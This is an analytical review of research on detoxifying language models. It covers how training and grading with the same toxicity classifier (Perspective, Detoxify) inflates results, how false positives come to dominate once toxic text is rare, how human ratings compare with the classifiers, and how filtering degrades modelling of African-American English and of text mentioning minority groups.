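In a 2026 example, Shao and colleagues use a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters to rewrite sentences from a hate-speech dataset. A much smaller model, trained on the original hate speech, runs alongside it. At each step, the method lowers the logits of the tokens that the small model favours most strongly compared with the large one. Their rewritten corpus also made GPT2-XL produce more empty outputs.

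The method produces several rewrites of each sentence at different temperatures and keeps the one with the highest value of

$$\lambda\,(1-t)+(1-\lambda)\,s$$

where *t* is the toxicity score from Detoxify, *s* is the similarity in meaning to the original, and λ is 0.5. A rewrite with a toxicity of 0.10 and a similarity of 0.80 gets 0.85. It beats one with a toxicity of 0.02 and a similarity of 0.70, which gets 0.84, so the choice can favour the more toxic rewrite.

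Shao and colleagues then trained GPT2-XL on the chosen sentences and tested it with prompts from ToxiGen. Toxicity probability fell from 0.54 to 0.18 for the kinds of hatred the training sentences covered, such as racism. For hatred of disabled people, which they had left out of training, it fell from 0.40 to 0.19. Detoxify, which had helped choose the training sentences, also scored the model's output in these tests.

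*Text Detoxification* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model specifically to rewrite toxic text. The reward combines a BERT classifier's estimate that the rewrite is non-toxic with the rewrite's similarity to the original.

### From training labels to grades

Hartmann and colleagues sorted 223 papers by how they used Perspective, and found that 29 used it to filter training data and 61 used it to evaluate language models. They describe a three-step loop. First, researchers use Perspective's scores to label training data. Second, they test models trained on those labels against Perspective's scores or against benchmarks that Perspective labelled. Third, they use Perspective to grade text generators built from its labels. In the last two steps, which overlap, a model does well by agreeing with Perspective, even where Perspective is wrong.

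They give DExperts as an example of the first step, but this is only partly right. Liu and colleagues trained the original experts on comments that people had rated. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt DExperts for their comparison, they trained the experts on web documents that Perspective had sorted. How much DExperts depends on its grader can therefore vary with the training data.

Training and evaluation are most dependent on each other when the same classifier is used for both. They are less dependent when the two classifiers are different but learned from the same comments, and least dependent when people who played no part in the training rate the output. Even then, the raters may share the classifier's definition of toxicity, since Welbl's and Wang's teams both based their rating instructions on Perspective's.

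Welbl and colleagues used two of these arrangements in one paper. To filter a model's outputs, they trained a separate BERT classifier so that they would not use Perspective for both filtering and evaluation. The model wrote up to four drafts, stopping when BERT scored one below 0.01. This lowered toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 0.44 to 0.05, further than any of the Perspective-filtered training sets did, so a method can score well without using the grader itself. They filtered the training data with Perspective, explaining in a footnote that it most closely matches the target of the automatic evaluation.

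The BERT filter was not fully independent either, because it was trained on the Civil Comments data, which people had rated under Jigsaw's scheme. Faal and colleagues trained their reward classifier on the same data and graded the results with Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Detoxify comes from three Jigsaw competitions and inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Rescoring a method with Detoxify, as TIDE did, is a useful check, but Detoxify is closely related to Perspective.

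| Experiment | What the classifier did | Classifier used in training or filtering | Automatic grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welbl and colleagues, training data | Dropped documents | Perspective | Perspective |
| Wang and colleagues | Chose documents | Perspective | Perspective |
| Lu and colleagues | Sorted text into five groups | Perspective | Perspective |
| Wu and colleagues | Gave a reward | Perspective | Perspective |
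| Cao and colleagues | Gave a reward | Perspective, with GPT-3.5 | Perspective |
| Wehner and Fritz | Chose preferred replies | RoBERTa | The same RoBERTa |
| Shao and colleagues | Helped choose rewrites | Detoxify | Detoxify |
| Welbl and colleagues, model outputs | Rejected drafts | BERT, trained on Civil Comments | Perspective |
| Faal and colleagues | Gave a reward | BERT, trained on Civil Comments | Perspective |

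### Why a shared error stays hidden

In the earlier example of 1,000 continuations, the classifier flags 40 toxic texts and 20 harmless ones and misses 10 toxic ones. If the model is then trained until the classifier flags nothing, and more text of the unflagged kind replaces the flagged texts, the number flagged drops from 60 to 0. People would still find about 11 toxic texts. The 20 harmless texts, which might include announcements of a gay film festival, would also be gone, and their loss would count as progress.

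The penalised reward makes this exact. If training found the best possible solution, the new model would give each text the probability

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

With β = 0.1, a text that scores 0.8 becomes about 3,000 times rarer relative to one that scores 0, whether it is an insult or a harmless sentence that the classifier has misjudged. If a veiled insult and a kind reply both score 0.1, their relative odds do not change. Real training only approximates this solution, but the classifier's scores are still its only information about toxicity.

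To see why a different grader helps, think of any grader's score as the true share of people who would call a text toxic, plus an error. The measured fall in toxicity is then

$$\text{true fall}+\text{fall in the grader's average error}$$

Training a model against a toxicity classifier tends to make the classifier's scores fall more than toxicity itself does, because texts it scores too high become rarer and texts it scores too low become more common. If the same classifier also grades the model, this extra drop counts as improvement. An unrelated grader's average error has no particular reason to change. A grader trained on the same comments as the classifier falls in between, because it shares some of the classifier's errors.

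Wehner and Fritz tested whether training against a detector makes it less reliable, an example of Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops working well once it becomes a target. They used probes, small classifiers that read a model's hidden states. When the model was trained on preferences chosen by the RoBERTa text classifier, newly trained probes ranked a toxic reply above a non-toxic one 77% of the time, compared with 93% when a probe had chosen the preferences. Toxicity was therefore harder to detect inside the model trained with the text classifier. But this was a single run, and the probes were trained on RoBERTa's labels, so they couldn't reveal mistakes in those labels.

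### Can a shared classifier still rank methods?

Researchers developing a new method mainly want to know whether it beats the old ones. If two methods optimise the same classifier equally hard, its errors should inflate both scores about equally and leave their ranking unchanged. Wang and colleagues relied on this when they filtered the self-generated text with Perspective to make the comparison with DAPT fair. The comparison of whole-text and sentence-by-sentence rewards is similar, although the sentence-by-sentence version gets more feedback from Perspective per text.

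Some evidence suggests that methods rank similarly when the grader changes. In Welbl's experiments, average human ratings mostly put the methods in the same order as Perspective did, although high Perspective scores became less trustworthy as detoxification grew stronger. *TIDIER* (2026), a study of hateful content in image generation, rescored the same images with three other evaluators. The scores differed, but the rankings had a correlation of at least 0.90 with the original ones, where 1 would mean the same order. However, that check covered only training-free methods, which have less opportunity to learn a classifier's errors.

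The argument fails when methods have had different access to the grader. A table in *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) reports much lower toxicity probabilities for Quark and PPO than for DExperts and GeDi. Quark and PPO were trained using Perspective's scores, but the original DExperts models were not. The gap reflects both how well the methods work and how much access they had to the grader.

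Some researchers remove the grader from training to see how much it contributed. In one test, Cao and colleagues rewarded a model based only on GPT-3.5's judgements, and it still got a better Perspective score than a model rewarded by Perspective itself. This suggests the improvement didn't depend on Perspective's particular errors, though their method also allows researchers to show GPT-3.5 the Perspective score.

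Shao and colleagues tested their pipeline with and without the step in which Detoxify helps choose a rewrite. Toxicity probability was 0.26 when the pipeline generated one rewrite per sentence and 0.28 when it chose among three. In this test, using Detoxify to help choose rewrites didn't improve the model's score when Detoxify also graded it. The full pipeline, which samples at several temperatures, reached 0.18, but the test doesn't show whether a wider choice of rewrites explains the difference.

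Human ratings are the strongest check, but few of these experiments include them. Wu's and Cao's teams had people assess their methods on other tasks and relied on automatic scores for detoxification. Lu and colleagues did ask people to compare Quark's continuations with those of each rival. Here are the results for the standard prompts, next to Perspective's figures for the rivals:

| Rival | Rival's toxicity probability (Quark: 0.035) | Quark judged less toxic | Quark judged more toxic |
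|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated GPT-2 Large | 0.520 | 21% | 7% |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 15% | 6% |
| DExperts | 0.128 | 14% | 10% |
| DAPT | 0.360 | 12% | 12% |
| PPO | 0.044 | 12% | 12% |

Human raters confirmed that Quark was less toxic than the untreated model. But they saw no overall difference between Quark and DAPT, even though Perspective gave DAPT a toxicity probability ten times Quark's. The paper says that raters found Quark less toxic than every rival, but these figures don't support that claim for DAPT or PPO. On a second set of prompts, for writing stories, raters did find Quark less toxic than DAPT, by 16% to 10%.

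The tie between Quark and DAPT in raters' comparisons doesn't prove that Quark only learned to lower its Perspective scores. Toxicity probability depends on the worst of 25 continuations, while a rater compares two texts. If every prompt carried the same risk, DAPT's toxicity probability of 0.360 would mean that about 1.8% of its continuations were toxic, and Quark's 0.035 would mean about 0.14%. Raters comparing ordinary continuations would rarely come across a difference of fewer than two texts in 100, so the tenfold gap in toxicity probability may be real despite the tie.

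Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by having people rate the text that Perspective scored as most toxic. Each of 19 models generated 25 continuations of each of 300 prompts, and raters saw the highest-scoring continuation from each set of 25. Across the models, average human and Perspective scores had a correlation of 0.97. This is good evidence that the improvement didn't come from fewer false alarms. It is much weaker evidence about toxic text that Perspective misses, because raters would see a veiled insult scoring 0.1 only if none of the other 24 continuations scored higher.

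## Do human raters agree with the scores?

People and toxicity classifiers mostly agree about which detoxified models are less toxic. They agree much less about the texts that still score high after strong detoxification, most of which people find harmless. Welbl and colleagues found this in 2021 when they tested one language model and its detoxified versions with the Perspective API and then with human raters.

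### What the classifier found

The model had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on web text from C4. Welbl and colleagues detoxified it with three methods, used separately and in combination: filtering the training data with Perspective, rejecting toxic drafts with a separate BERT classifier, and steering the model's hidden states with PPLM. The table gives the toxicity probability of each version.

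| Version of the model | No prompt | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| PPLM | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Strictest data filter | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Output filter | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Strictest data filter and output filter | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| All three methods | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The best earlier result, for PPLM on GPT-2, was a toxicity probability of 0.49 on toxic prompts and 0.17 on non-toxic ones. The combined methods cut these figures about 6-fold and 17-fold. Adding PPLM to the two filters barely changed toxicity probability, because so little toxicity was left to remove. In a summary of the work, Welbl and colleagues wrote that they seemed to have exhausted the metric, which was why they turned to human raters.

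### How the raters worked

The sample for each version of the model had 300 texts of up to 100 tokens, each cut off at the last complete sentence. Because a random sample would have contained hardly any high scores, 35% of the texts came from each of the two lowest score bands (below 0.25, and 0.25 to 0.5) and 15% from each of the two highest. A quarter of the texts followed toxic prompts.

This design also limited how much abuse the raters had to read. Even so, 62% of them said at some point that the work affected their well-being more than similar tasks without toxic text.

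At least three of the 49 raters judged each text. They saw the prompt and the continuation in different colours and rated only the continuation, taking the prompt into account. One example in their instructions was "Poor people don't deserve to live in nice houses". The words "in nice houses" are harmless alone, but here they complete an insult, so the continuation is toxic. The continuation would not be toxic if the sentence ended "in squalor" instead.

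Raters could label a text "very toxic", "toxic", "not toxic" or "not sure". Welbl and colleagues counted the first two as 1 and "not toxic" as 0, dropped the "not sure" answers (about 1%), and averaged the rest. In each model's overall average, they gave less weight to texts from the bands they had over-sampled.

To measure how far the raters agreed with each other, they used Krippendorff's alpha:

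$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

*D*ₒ is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same text, and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between two ratings picked at random from the whole study. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. Suppose 20% of all ratings are "toxic" and the rest are "not toxic". Two random ratings then differ 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. If two people rating the same text differ 16% of the time, alpha is 1 − 0.16/0.32 = 0.5.

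Agreement among raters (alpha) was 0.49 for the untreated model and 0.48 across all versions, so raters disagreed about half as often as chance would predict. Earlier studies of toxicity and hate speech had reported similar levels. Some of the mismatch between the classifier and people therefore arises because people disagree with each other over cases such as sarcasm.

### The averages fell together

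The raters agreed that the detoxification methods reduced toxicity. Versions of the model with lower average Perspective scores mostly had lower average human toxicity ratings too. For the untreated model, raters were also more likely to call a text toxic if it had a higher Perspective score.

This is good evidence that the methods worked, and that Perspective can rank a range of models roughly correctly. But an average is weak evidence about the highest scores, because few of a detoxified model's texts get them. The two standard metrics, expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability, depend on those texts.

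### High scores stopped meaning toxic

Welbl and colleagues separately examined continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75. For the untreated model, human ratings of these texts correlated closely with the scores. As detoxification grew stronger, the average human rating fell to near zero while the average Perspective score stayed at about 0.85. After strong detoxification, most of the texts that scored above 0.75 were false positives.

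If Perspective's scores were calibrated, as their paper assumes, then in a group of texts averaging 0.85, about 85% would be toxic. Hartmann and colleagues say the score doesn't match the share of raters who would call a text toxic, and it clearly didn't for these texts.

Some of the classifier's mistakes are hard to explain. After the strictest data filter and the output filter, one of the model's continuations praised a refreshing beer with a hint of spiciness and received a toxicity score of 0.90. An advertisement for double bass and bassoon lessons scored 0.95. A review of music software called "Idiot B+" scored 0.81, probably because of the word "Idiot".

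The evidence is weakest for the most strongly detoxified version, which combined all three methods. About 45 of the 300 texts for each version should have come from the top band, but the researchers found only three for this one. A different three texts could easily have changed its result. The decline across several versions is more convincing than any single figure.

A Spearman rank correlation of 1 would mean that the classifier and the raters put the texts in the same order of toxicity, and 0 would mean that the two orders were unrelated.

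| Version of the model | Perspective and raters | BERT and raters |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| PPLM | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Strictest data filter | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Output filter | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Strictest data filter and output filter | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| All three methods | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Perspective's scores agreed less with the raters after either kind of filtering, and least after both. PPLM didn't lower agreement, and adding it to the two filters brought the correlation back to 0.49.

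The BERT column is also surprising, because BERT's correlation with the raters rose slightly after filtering. The filter used BERT's scores to reject drafts, so we might expect those scores to become less informative. One possible reason is that the filter stopped after four drafts and kept the one with the lowest score. A text could then have a high BERT score only if all four drafts did, which probably happened mostly when the model really was producing abuse.

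Within the top band, the correlation between Perspective's scores and the raters' scores on toxic prompts fell from 0.65 for the untreated model to 0.13 after the strictest data filter. On non-toxic prompts, it fell from −0.11 to −0.33. These groups are small, so I would not draw any conclusion from the negative sign.

### The word "gay"

Welbl and colleagues noticed that many of the false positives mentioned a minority group. Of the untreated model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 4.1% contained "gay", compared with 0.7% of all its continuations. After the strictest data filter, the share among high-scoring continuations rose to 30.2%. For "muslim", it rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. Classifiers over-flag such words partly because the abusive comments in their training data often contain them.

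Among flagged texts, the ratio of those with the word "gay" to those without it rose from about 0.043 to 0.43. Flagged texts without the word therefore shrank in number by a factor ten times as large as those with it, because filtering removed most of the former and left the latter behind. The ratio could have risen even if the model did not write about gay people more often.

One of the researchers read 50 of these continuations, chosen at random, and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% to be toxic and 34% to be unclear. This is one person's rough estimate, but it suggests that false positives and toxic texts were about equally common in this group.

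### Why false positives take over

A classifier doesn't need to get worse for its flags to become mostly wrong. It's enough for toxic text to become rare. Write *d* for the share of toxic texts the classifier catches, *f* for the share of harmless texts it wrongly flags, and π for the share of all texts that are toxic. Precision, the share of flagged texts that really are toxic, is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi+f\,(1-\pi)}$$

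Suppose the classifier catches 80% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. Here is what it would do with 10,000 texts:

| Share of texts that are toxic | Toxic texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 180 | 82% |
| 5% | 400 | 190 | 68% |
| 2% | 160 | 196 | 45% |
| 0.5% | 40 | 199 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 200 | 4% |

As the model improves, the true positives disappear, but the number of false positives hardly changes because nearly all the texts were harmless to begin with. With these error rates, most flags are wrong once fewer than about 2.4% of texts are toxic.

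Between the first row and the fourth, the amount of toxic text falls 20-fold, but the number of flagged texts falls only from 980 to 239. If the model wrote no toxic text, the classifier would still flag 200 texts. A fall in toxicity probability from 0.02 to 0.01 could therefore just mean that the model writes less of the harmless text that the classifier misjudges.

Base rates probably don't explain everything Welbl and colleagues saw. Suppose that harmless texts containing "gay" made up 4.1% of the 980 flags in the first row, and that their number stayed the same. They would make up about 17% of the 239 flags in the fourth row, well short of the 30.2% in the study. The invented error rates may be wrong for Perspective. Filtering may also change which toxic texts remain. If it mostly removes obvious insults and leaves subtle ones, *d* falls as well as π, and precision drops faster than in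 the table. The human study contains too few high-scoring texts to separate these effects.

### Why good agreement can mislead

Before relying on Perspective's scores, three members of the RealToxicityPrompts team compared them with their own judgements. They agreed with Perspective on 88% of 100 human-written web documents but only 80% of 100 texts generated by GPT-2. The correlation was also lower for the generated texts, at 0.65 compared with 0.83. With samples of 100, the difference in agreement could be chance, but the drop in correlation is harder to attribute to chance. GPT-2 had not been detoxified, so some of the mismatch between people and the classifier existed before detoxification.

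Agreement looks better in a more recent check on human writing. For *Toxicity in State Sponsored Information Operations* (2025), two people used Perspective's definitions to label 500 English Twitter posts, half of them toxic. They agreed with each other on 90.4% of the posts, while one agreed with Perspective on 89.7% and the other on 92.8%. By this measure, Perspective was about as good as another human rater.

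But a classifier's flags are more likely to be right in a half-toxic sample than in one where toxic text is rare. Suppose a classifier misjudged 10% of toxic posts and 10% of harmless ones. In a balanced sample, it would agree with people 90% of the time, and 90% of its flags would be right. In a sample of 10,000 texts with only 50 toxic ones, it would still agree with people 90% of the time, but it would flag 45 toxic texts and 995 harmless ones, so only about 4% of its flags would be right. We can learn little about a detoxified model from an agreement rate unless the sample has about the same proportion of toxic text as the model's output.

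### A large automatic gain and a small human one

The human evaluation of DExperts, which steers a model with an expert and an anti-expert, seems at first to contradict its automatic scores. DExperts lowered the toxicity probability of GPT-2 Large from 0.520 to 0.128. But when Liu and colleagues asked people to compare the two models' continuations, they rated DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than the reverse. Raters found the two equally fluent.

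For this comparison, Liu and colleagues drew two pairs of continuations for each of 120 non-toxic prompts, and three crowd workers judged each of the 240 pairs. As in the comparison of Quark with DAPT, the workers saw ordinary continuations, whereas toxicity probability depends on the most toxic of 25 continuations.

If every prompt carried the same risk, the two toxicity probabilities would imply that about 2.9% of GPT-2's continuations and about 0.5% of DExperts' were toxic. In 240 pairs, we would expect about seven toxic continuations from GPT-2 and one from DExperts. If raters noticed only those, DExperts' win rate would be about 2 percentage points higher than its loss rate.

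The actual figure of 10% is several times larger, so the human result is, if anything, stronger than the automatic scores would predict, likely for two reasons. Toxic continuations cluster on certain prompts, so the true rate for GPT-2 is higher than 2.9%. Raters can also prefer the milder of two texts when neither scores above the 0.5 toxicity threshold.

Both measures can therefore be right. A reader will rarely notice the difference between the models from one continuation, but will often notice it after reading 25 for each prompt. In 2022, Wang and colleagues had raters judge the continuation the metric uses, the highest-scoring of 25. Their models included a version of DExperts, and the raters' average scores closely followed Perspective's.

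A correlation between model averages shows whether people and the classifier rank the models alike. It would stay just as high if Perspective scored every model's worst texts too high by the same amount, so a high correlation is consistent with the false positives that Welbl and colleagues found.

### Human checks in 2026

Recent papers still include human ratings, but usually on a small scale. In *CausalDetox*, which steers selected attention heads, Wang and colleagues gave three versions of LLaMA-3-8B 20 prompts from each of three datasets. Two of the paper's authors rated the continuations without knowing which version had produced which text. The table shows their ratings next to the average Detoxify scores for the same datasets, with each dataset weighted equally.

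| Version of LLaMA-3-8B | Share rated toxic by people | Average Detoxify score |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.240 | 0.341 |
| Older head selection (ITI) | 0.203 | 0.274 |
| CausalDetox | 0.184 | 0.254 |

CausalDetox reduced human-rated toxicity by 23% and the Detoxify score by 26%. The older method reduced them by 15% and 20%. People and the classifier agree well here, as we would expect when around a fifth of the texts are toxic and false positives don't yet dominate.

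The sample is too small to confirm the ranking, though. The difference between the unsteered model and CausalDetox is about three texts in 60, while the two raters agreed on 87% of texts and so disagreed on about eight in 60. The 87% also looks higher than Welbl's alpha of 0.48 partly because it includes agreement by chance. If about 21% of ratings are "toxic", two people answering at random at that rate would agree 67% of the time, and correcting for this brings the agreement down to about 0.6.

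*When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* (2026), a study of rewriting toxic sentences, distinguishes automatic results from human ones. It ranks rewrites by combining the drop in Perspective score with similarity to the original, and calls a rewrite that scores higher a "proxy win" rather than a preference. The distinction is useful partly because, when a request to Perspective fails, the program records a toxicity score of 0.5 that neither a classifier nor a person gave.

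*On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) contains the clearest recent example of the base-rate problem. Knowledge editing changes selected weights in a model to alter a specific behaviour, here answering harmful requests such as how to hack a cash machine. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, classified each answer as safe or unsafe. Whether an answer is unsafe is a broader question than whether it is rude, but the same base-rate arithmetic applies.

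The test set had 100 items. Two people labelled the English answers of the model Qwen2-7B before and after editing, and settled their disagreements by discussion. Before editing, the judge counted 84 unsafe answers and the people 88. Afterwards, the judge counted 7 and the people 3. Agreement was 96% both times, which means four disagreements in each set of 100. Since the totals also differ by four, all the disagreements in each set must go the same way:

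| | Unsafe to both | Unsafe only to the judge | Unsafe only to people | Safe to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 84 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| After editing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 93 |

Every answer the judge flagged before editing was unsafe, but only three of the seven it flagged after editing were. Nothing suggests that the judge had changed. It missed 4 of 88 unsafe answers before editing and wrongly flagged 4 of 97 safe ones afterwards, so the same two error rates, both between 4% and 5%, could fit both sets. Editing removed nearly all the unsafe answers and created many more safe ones that the judge could wrongly flag.

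Dong and colleagues conclude from the agreement rates that their evaluation is reliable. It is reliable for showing that editing had a large effect. The judge slightly understated the improvement, measuring a 92% fall in unsafe answers where human raters found 97%. But the evaluation would be a poor way to compare two editing methods that each left only a handful of unsafe answers. The counts may also be slightly off, because two of the results for Chinese can't be exact on 100 answers.

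The human check used Qwen2-7B because editing damaged its output the least. In another test, three of the other models responded almost entirely with repetition, such as "Car. Car. Car.", which the judge counted as safe. A human rater asked only whether that answer is unsafe would also have to call it safe.

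## What does a model lose when its toxicity scores are pushed down?

Detoxification can make a model worse at predicting and continuing harmless text, especially the kinds that toxicity classifiers wrongly flag. Classifiers too often flag mentions of minority groups and text in African-American English, so people who write such text, or are mentioned in it, are affected most. Two teams measured the effect in 2021, and few researchers have repeated their tests on newer models.

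### How a classifier's errors reach the model

If a classifier gives high toxicity scores to harmless sentences containing the word "gay", using PPLM to lower a model's scores also steers the model away from the word. Training a model further on text labelled non-toxic has a similar effect if the labels contain the same error, because the word appears less often in that text and the model learns to give it a lower probability.

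Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, looked for this effect in GPT-2 medium. They tried four methods: PPLM, GeDi, DAPT (further training on non-toxic text), and a filter that generated ten continuations and kept the one with the lowest toxicity score. All four relied on the Civil Comments data, from which the team had dropped comments that between 10% and 50% of raters called toxic, so the remaining labels were fairly clear-cut.

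Their first test measured the models' perplexity on existing tweets, without having them generate text. Some tweets came in matched pairs, one in African-American English and the other in White-aligned English, the variety associated with white Americans. Another set of 1,000 tweets mentioned minority identities, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The team used the Perspective API to separate out the toxic tweets.

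With PPLM, perplexity rose 2.1-fold on non-toxic White-aligned tweets and 4.3-fold on tweets mentioning minority identities. The model therefore gave a typical token about half its former probability in the White-aligned tweets and less than a quarter in those mentioning minority identities. Perplexity also rose disproportionately on African-American English.

Before steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English. As the team increased GeDi's strength, the ratio rose to almost 400. GeDi raises its estimated probability that the text is non-toxic to the power of this strength, so a bias in the estimate compounds. Suppose the estimate is typically 0.9 for White-aligned tweets and 0.6 for their African-American English versions. Ignoring the final rescaling of probabilities, each unit of strength would multiply the perplexity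 ratio by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. At a strength of 12, a ratio of 3 would become about 390.

The figure of 400 comes from strong steering. Xu and colleagues set GeDi's strength to 0.3 for the main comparison because the default of 30 made perplexity on the tweets nearly infinite. A model can assign almost no probability to existing text and still write readable text, so they also asked people to judge what the models wrote.

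For this second test, the models continued the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect, and three crowdworkers compared each continuation with one from untreated GPT-2. All four methods produced less toxic text than GPT-2, but all except DAPT also produced less fluent text, and more than 80% of crowdworkers found GeDi's text less relevant to the topic. Quality was consistently lower after African-American English prompts, especially in relevance to the topic. Crowdworkers preferred GeDi's continuation on relevance only half as often after these prompts as after White-aligned ones. In one example, GeDi continued the African-American English version of a tweet with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

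Xu and colleagues argue that speakers of the dialect might have to change how they write to get useful answers. They also describe how Microsoft's Zo chatbot would discuss Christianity but not Islam.

Xu and colleagues warn that part of the damage probably arises because the methods were trained on news comments and tested on tweets. This could explain why perplexity rose even on White-aligned tweets. The matched pairs rule out differences in platform and subject between the dialects, but African-American English tweets may still be further from news comments in style. The identity tweets have no matched versions, so the gap between 2.1 and 4.3 may partly reflect their subjects. Xu and colleagues attribute the extra damage to biased labels, which is plausible, but they didn't repeat the experiment with better labels.

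### What strict filtering costs

Welbl and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 1.4-billion-parameter model. They measured loss, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity, and lower values are better. The table compares versions of the model trained on web text from C4 after removing documents above different toxicity thresholds. The last column shows accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of how well a model uses distant context.

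| Model | Loss, all C4 | Loss, C4 scoring below 0.1 | Loss, C4 scoring 0.5 or more | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters, unfiltered | 2.37 | 2.30 | 2.62 | 50.1% |
| Dropped above 0.2 | 2.42 | 2.33 | 3.16 | 48.5% |
| Dropped above 0.1 | 2.48 | 2.32 | 3.28 | 43.9% |
| Dropped above 0.05 | 2.66 | 2.47 | 3.52 | 34.9% |
| 417 million parameters, unfiltered | 2.62 | 2.55 | 2.91 | 41.9% |

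The most strictly filtered model predicted web text about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third its size, and it did worse than that smaller model on LAMBADA. Its loss rose most on toxic documents, which is partly the purpose of filtering. Its loss also rose from 2.30 to 2.47 on the least toxic documents, which is harder to justify. The two milder filters barely changed the loss on those documents.

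Welbl and colleagues saw no sign of overfitting on the smaller training sets, so the damage probably depends on which documents the filter removed as well as how many. Human raters hardly noticed the damage, and scored the filtered model within about four percentage points of the unfiltered one on grammar, comprehensibility and consistency with the prompt. Filtering also made the model slightly less useful for detecting toxicity. A classifier built on its hidden states had an F1 score (which combines precision with the share of toxic texts caught) of 0.73, compared with 0.78 for the unfiltered model.

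Filtering raised the model's loss more for some groups than for others. On Wikipedia sentences about actors, the unfiltered model had almost the same loss for women (3.414) and men (3.412), but filtering raised it more for women. Among four American ethnic groups, the unfiltered model was best at predicting text about Hispanic Americans, with a loss of 3.46 compared with 3.68 for European Americans, but filtering raised the loss most for Hispanic Americans.

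Filtering increased the model's loss more on tweets in African-American English than on White-aligned tweets, which widened an existing gap. The unfiltered model's losses were 5.53 and 4.77, respectively. Perspective scored 27.9% of the African-American English tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the White-aligned ones, so a filter based on its scores would probably remove a larger share of the text in that dialect.

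The low thresholds may have made this worse. Welbl and colleagues point out that content moderators are advised to use thresholds of 0.7 to 0.9, and that Jigsaw aimed its corrections for bias at that range. A filter set at 0.05 relies on scores that those corrections may not have improved.

### Is the model more toxic in one dialect?

Welbl and colleagues also used tweets in each dialect as prompts. The table shows the toxicity probability according to Perspective and the average human toxicity rating for 100 continuations from each combination of model and dialect. The human ratings have standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04.

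| Model | Perspective, African-American English | Perspective, White-aligned English | People, African-American English | People, White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Strictest filter | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Perspective scored the model's text as more toxic when the prompts were in African-American English, both before and after filtering, but human raters found similar levels of toxicity in both dialects. Welbl and colleagues take this mismatch as a sign of the limits of automatic scoring, which fits their findings on Perspective's scores for the tweets themselves.

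The human sample is too small to settle the question, though. If every prompt were equally likely to produce a toxic continuation, toxicity probabilities of 0.72 and 0.59 over 25 continuations would mean that about 5.0% and 3.5% of the unfiltered model's continuations were toxic. People would have to detect a gap of 1.5 percentage points, but the uncertainty in the difference between their two ratings is about 4.5 points. The real gap could be larger if toxic continuations cluster on certain prompts, but the ratings don't show whether Perspective is right about it.

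### How a small average hides a large gap

A model's average loss barely reflects how well it models a dialect that rarely appears in the test data. About 0.07% of C4 documents are in African-American English. If a model's loss on those documents rose by 2, its perplexity on them would be more than seven times as high, but its average loss over all documents would rise by only 0.0014.

Measuring each group separately solves that problem, but loss can still miss a bias introduced by filtering a model's outputs. Welbl and colleagues prove this for a filter that draws a text from the model and always keeps it if the classifier passes it. If the classifier flags the text, the filter keeps it with a small probability ε and otherwise draws again. Let *p*(*x*) be the model's original probability of producing a text *x*, and *c*(*x*) the probability that the filter keeps it, which is either 1 or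 ε. The new probability is

$$p'(x)=\frac{p(x)\,c(x)}{Z}$$

where *Z* is the share of all drafts that the filter keeps. *Z* is at most 1, so dividing by it can't lower the result, and *c*(*x*) is at least ε. The new probability is therefore at least ε*p*(*x*). Taking −ln of both sides and dividing by the number of tokens *n* gives

$$\text{rise in loss per token}\le-\frac{\ln\varepsilon}{n}$$

Suppose a classifier flags every text that mentions women actors, however harmless, and an output filter discards three-quarters of the flagged drafts. Even so, for texts of 20 tokens, the loss per token can rise by at most −ln(0.25)/20, or 0.07. The strictest training-data filter raised average loss on C4 by 0.29, about four times as much.

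A stricter filter can remove practically every mention of a group and still look mild in long texts. If ε is one in 100 million, the limit is 0.92 for a 20-token text, which would be easy to notice, but only 0.037 for a 500-token text. The limit shrinks because the filter reduces the probability of the whole text once, and dividing by *n* spreads that reduction over all its tokens. At this ε, if 1% of the model's drafts mentioned women actors, only about one in 10 billion of the texts it released would.

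Welbl and colleagues calculated that keeping the best of four drafts raised loss by at most 0.09 to 0.13 for each of the gender and ethnic groups they examined. Even a badly biased classifier could have produced such small and similar figures. The researchers conclude that a large gap in loss is evidence of bias, but a small one doesn't rule it out.

Xu and colleagues faced the same limitation with their output filter. They left it out of the perplexity test because it only chooses among finished texts, so the underlying model's perplexity doesn't change. Crowdworkers still found the filtered continuations less fluent than GPT-2's, and less relevant to the topic after African-American English prompts. Counting how often the released text mentions each group would also help detect what the filter removes.

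### Evidence from newer models

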